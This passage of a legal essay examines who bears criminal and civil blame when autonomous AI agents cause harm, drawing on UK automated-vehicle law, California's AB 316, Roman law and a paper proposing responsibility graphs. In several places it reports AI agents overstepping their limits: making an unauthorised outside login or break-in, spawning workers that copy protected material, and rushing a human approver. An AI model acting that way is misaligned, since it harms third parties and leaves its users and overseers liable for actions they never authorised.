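The maximum sentence for giving false information or withholding information rises to 14 years if the truth would have revealed a higher risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The wording appears to cover nominated individuals and senior managers too, because they count as having committed the original offence.

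The nominated individual's position is rather like Park's. She can be guilty of an offence that somebody else in the company caused, and the company's precautions don't excuse her. But she agreed to the role and knows what she has to answer for. The senior manager is guilty only if he went along with the offence, which is an ordinary kind of fault.

If the company told the truth and the car kills a pedestrian anyway, the act makes nobody guilty of bad driving. A prosecutor could still charge an engineer or the company with manslaughter, but only for a very serious failure. Parliament has in effect accepted a responsibility gap for some deaths and concentrated criminal blame on lies, concealment and unlicensed use. That seems reasonable, because each of those involves a human decision that a court can examine, unlike a turn made by the car.

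The scheme is untested. The government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles, and that statement was still a draft when ITS UK, an industry association, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* in September 2026.

A similar law for AI agents would probably treat the version C manager as a user and make her immune for what the agents did in an authorised configuration. She would lose that immunity if she had removed a block on outside logins. The rules on handing over control would also be useful. A car must give its user enough time to prepare to take over, and must keep driving safely in the meantime. The employee described earlier had only 18 seconds for each of the agents' requests, which was not enough. Agents could meet the standard by waiting for his answer and treating silence as a refusal.

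Licensing agents would be harder than licensing cars. Officials can test a car on a particular kind of road against published traffic rules, but an orchestrator may compare freight tariffs and write software on the same day. Licensing looks more workable for a few dangerous uses, such as testing how well agents can hack. A laboratory director who ran those tests without a licensed overseer would be guilty for her own decision, whatever the agents did.

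### California's ban on one excuse

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a claim by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law doesn't name a particular person as responsible.

The legislature acted early. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) found no case in which this defence had succeeded, though it did find an attempt in Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", but a tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

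Two business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text expressly allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

For that reason the law doesn't decide who was at fault. If the rival sued the manager in version C for negligence, the manager couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. But the rival would still have to prove that the manager had been careless, and the manager could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the login. In practice, that argument is similar to the one the law rules out.

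The new law has even less to do with criminal guilt. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes it as a prohibition on "civil defendants". In a criminal trial, the manager wouldn't need a special defence based on the agent's autonomy. She could use evidence that she neither wanted the login nor knew about it to contest the mental element, which the American constitution requires the prosecutor to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

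A state might get around this by changing the offence. In Montana v. Egelhoff (1996), the Supreme Court allowed Montana to stop juries from considering a defendant's voluntary drunkenness when deciding his state of mind. The justice with the deciding vote treated the rule as redefining the crime. A legislature could perhaps do something similar for people who launch AI agents, but the state would then convict some of them of hacking without proof that they intended any, and the legislature should say so openly.

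### Roman masters and AI agents

*Operational Agency*, a 2026 paper on liability for agentic AI, discusses how to trace an agent's conduct to human fault without making the agent a legal person. It opens with Roman law, under which slaves had no legal personality, but a master could let a slave manage a fund, the *peculium*, and do business with it. If the master had ordered a transaction, he was liable for the whole debt. Otherwise he was generally liable only up to the value of the fund.

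This is a good precedent for making the owner of an AI agent pay its debts, but it has little bearing on punishment. The Roman rules on damage are more relevant. According to the jurist Ulpian, if a slave unlawfully killed somebody else's slave or animal and the master knew, the law treated the master as having done it himself. If he hadn't known, he could hand over the slave instead of paying. That is nearly the difference between versions B and C. But these were claims for money, and slaves were human beings who could intend what they did, so we can't infer from these rules that a master is guilty of a crime when nobody had a guilty mind.

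The paper's other model is corporate punishment, in which courts attribute employees' intentions and knowledge to the company. *Operational Agency* proposes using evidence about AI in a similar way. After a harm, a court would examine the goals built into the system as evidence of intent, the harms it could predict as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. The court would then draw a graph linking the people, companies and agents involved, and rate each link heavy, moderate or light according to how much it contributed to the harm.

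In the paper's main example, a user asks a lead agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates worker agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. If the developer had rewarded speed over legality, ignored warnings in the system's logs and installed weak filters, the developer's link to the copying would be strong and the user's would be weak. The user's link would also be strong if she had told the agent to get around a competitor's access restrictions.

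The graph would help an investigator in version C. The manager's link would probably be light, and heavier ones might lead to whoever gave the workers unrestricted access. Her defence would also benefit from the paper's point that if a system creates workers without telling the user, the user's ignorance results from somebody else's design.

The method is much weaker as a way of blaming individuals. A goal that an engineer deliberately wrote into a system is good evidence of what she wanted. But modern models also pick up tendencies in training that nobody chose, as OpenAI suspects happened before the Hugging Face break-in, and such tendencies aren't evidence of anybody's intent. A warning in a log also doesn't show that a particular engineer knew of the danger. The paper would treat developers as knowing about risks that their own systems flagged, which amounts to saying that they should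 have known, and that isn't enough for most serious crimes.

The paper's five case studies concern a robotaxi crash, discrimination in housing and in hiring, a police system for detecting gunshots, and software that allegedly helped landlords fix rents. None is a criminal case. In the robotaxi crash, a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) in 2023 because its software assessed the collision incorrectly and made the car pull over. The graph assigns heavy responsibility to a design choice and so to the company. To prosecute an engineer, the police would still have to find out who chose that manoeuvre, what she knew about its dangers and whether she could have changed it.

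*Operational Agency* doesn't claim to close every gap. It rejects strict liability and finds no fault where the harm was unforeseeable and the safeguards were sound. For criminal cases, it treats the AI as an innocent agent and the person who wilfully uses it as the offender. That covers the manager in version A, who asked for the break-in and would be guilty even without this theory. In version C, nobody used the agents to commit a crime, so the graph can't identify an offender.
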